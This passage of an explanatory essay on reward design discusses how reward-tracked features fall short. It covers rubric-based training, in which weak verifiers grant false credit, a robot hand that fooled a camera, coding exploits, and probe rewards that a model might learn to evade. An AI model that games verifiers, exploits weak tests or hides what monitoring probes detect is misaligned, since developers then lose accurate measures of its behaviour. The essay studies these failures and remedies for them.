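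Some concepts are easier to match. An AI with a completely different model of the world would probably still notice trees, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. The same may be true of dirt. On the ghosts, a commenter who had raised the same problem in earlier posts replied that people often find out that something they cared about doesn't exist, and that the AI should learn how they would want it to handle such cases instead of following a general rule for matching concepts imposed by its designers. This seems sensible, but the AI would then have the same difficulties learning this preference as it has learning people's other values.

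The designer also chooses values when deciding which distinctions to draw. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz describes Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane and chooses double, which is slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating would protect birds much better, but he doesn't think to sort windows by coating. On the usual view, he values birds fully but plans badly. Aronowitz argues that if he regularly overlooks distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about birds, because how people divide up possibilities is part of what they value.

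Her argument is about people and other agents with limited minds. She accepts that if an engineer fixes a robot's reward first and then chooses the states that serve it best, the states only reflect the reward. But the person who writes the reward still divides up the world as people do. A designer who describes a floor as ten tiles, each clean or dirty, has given scratches a weight of zero, perhaps without deciding to. Either way, the robot will treat scratched and unscratched tiles alike.

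### Features that a model detects

Few features are easy to measure with existing tools, so designers increasingly train a model to detect them. The agent can then learn to fool the model. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball because this looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

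Developers now often use rubrics to train language models on questions that have no single right answer. A rubric is a list of criteria with weights. Another language model, the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the verifier accepts that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. A medical rubric might give 5 points for warning against combining two drugs, 3 for naming a symptom to watch for and 2 for suggesting a pharmacist. If the verifier accepts all but the symptom criterion, the answer earns 7 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.7. This is Lang and Forré's sum with the verifier's judgements in place of the true features.

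Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the verifier had newly accepted. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three models rejected.

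| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising while the reward from the three checkers levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, this model performed best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Larger Qwen models showed the same pattern on medical questions.

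Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer implied but never stated, or accepted something that was only on the same topic.

The strong verifier didn't fix problems with the rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved mostly on criteria that reward an answer for including something, but its answers had become less accurate, concise and relevant. This resembles the robot that gave up repairs for cleaning, although Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence for the cause.

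Researchers have proposed several remedies. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting stronger judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' scores. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice, but it can't add criteria missing from the original rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors while keeping the original requirements, which is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

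For code, developers can replace the verifier with automatic tests, but the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Weak tests don't always lead to cheating, though. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily generalize cheating from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily when the researchers fine-tuned them directly.

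### Rewards read from a model's internal features

A developer can also look for a feature inside a language model, because the model may represent whether a claim is true even when it can't reliably say so. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used such features to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained small detectors, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. Some probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each one, and most of the reward came from other probes' scores for its retractions and corrections.

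The whole system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from the model being more careful after corrections were inserted into its text as it wrote, 13 came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary writing. It made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, against 63.6), so the reduction didn't come from saying less. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

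The main objection to Byrnes's proposal to reward an agent for its thoughts is that training a model against a probe might teach it to hide what the probe looks for. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. The new model couldn't evade the probes by changing its own internal activity, but it could still learn to write text that the frozen copy misjudged. They found no sign of this, but say it might appear with more training. Because the probes ran on a frozen copy, the experiment doesn't test Byrnes's harder case, in which the reward depends on the internal activity of the model being trained.

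The 58% figure also depends on Gemini, which provided the labels used to train the probes and graded the results. A kind of error that Gemini consistently misses would probably go undetected in both the labels and the grades. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### When a feature reward is only a signal

Any reward fits Lang and Forré's formula. They point out that one can always use a single feature called "goodness", with a weight of 1 and a strength equal to the return itself. This gives no information about the world, since measuring the feature would require already knowing the return.

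As *reward-lens* (2026) explains, a learned reward model ends by multiplying its internal features by a list of weights to produce one number. The arithmetic is the same as in the formula, but the features are whatever helped the network predict people's judgements, and they may not match anything a person would recognise.

We can test whether a reward still depends on a feature of the world by considering an action that changes the detector's output but not the feature. If the action raises the agent's score, the reward depends on the signal, even if the designer described it as a reward for the feature. A robot scored on how many tiles look clean fails this test, while Hibbard's robot passes unless its model of the world represents a covered floor as clean.

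By this test, a rubric is partly a signal, and how much depends on the verifier. At the end of training with the weak verifier on medical questions, the answers probably didn't meet at least 65% of the newly accepted criteria, by weight. A model trained this way receives only the total score, so it learns from false credit the same way it learns from true credit. The separate criteria help the developers, who can see which ones the verifier wrongly accepted and rewrite them.
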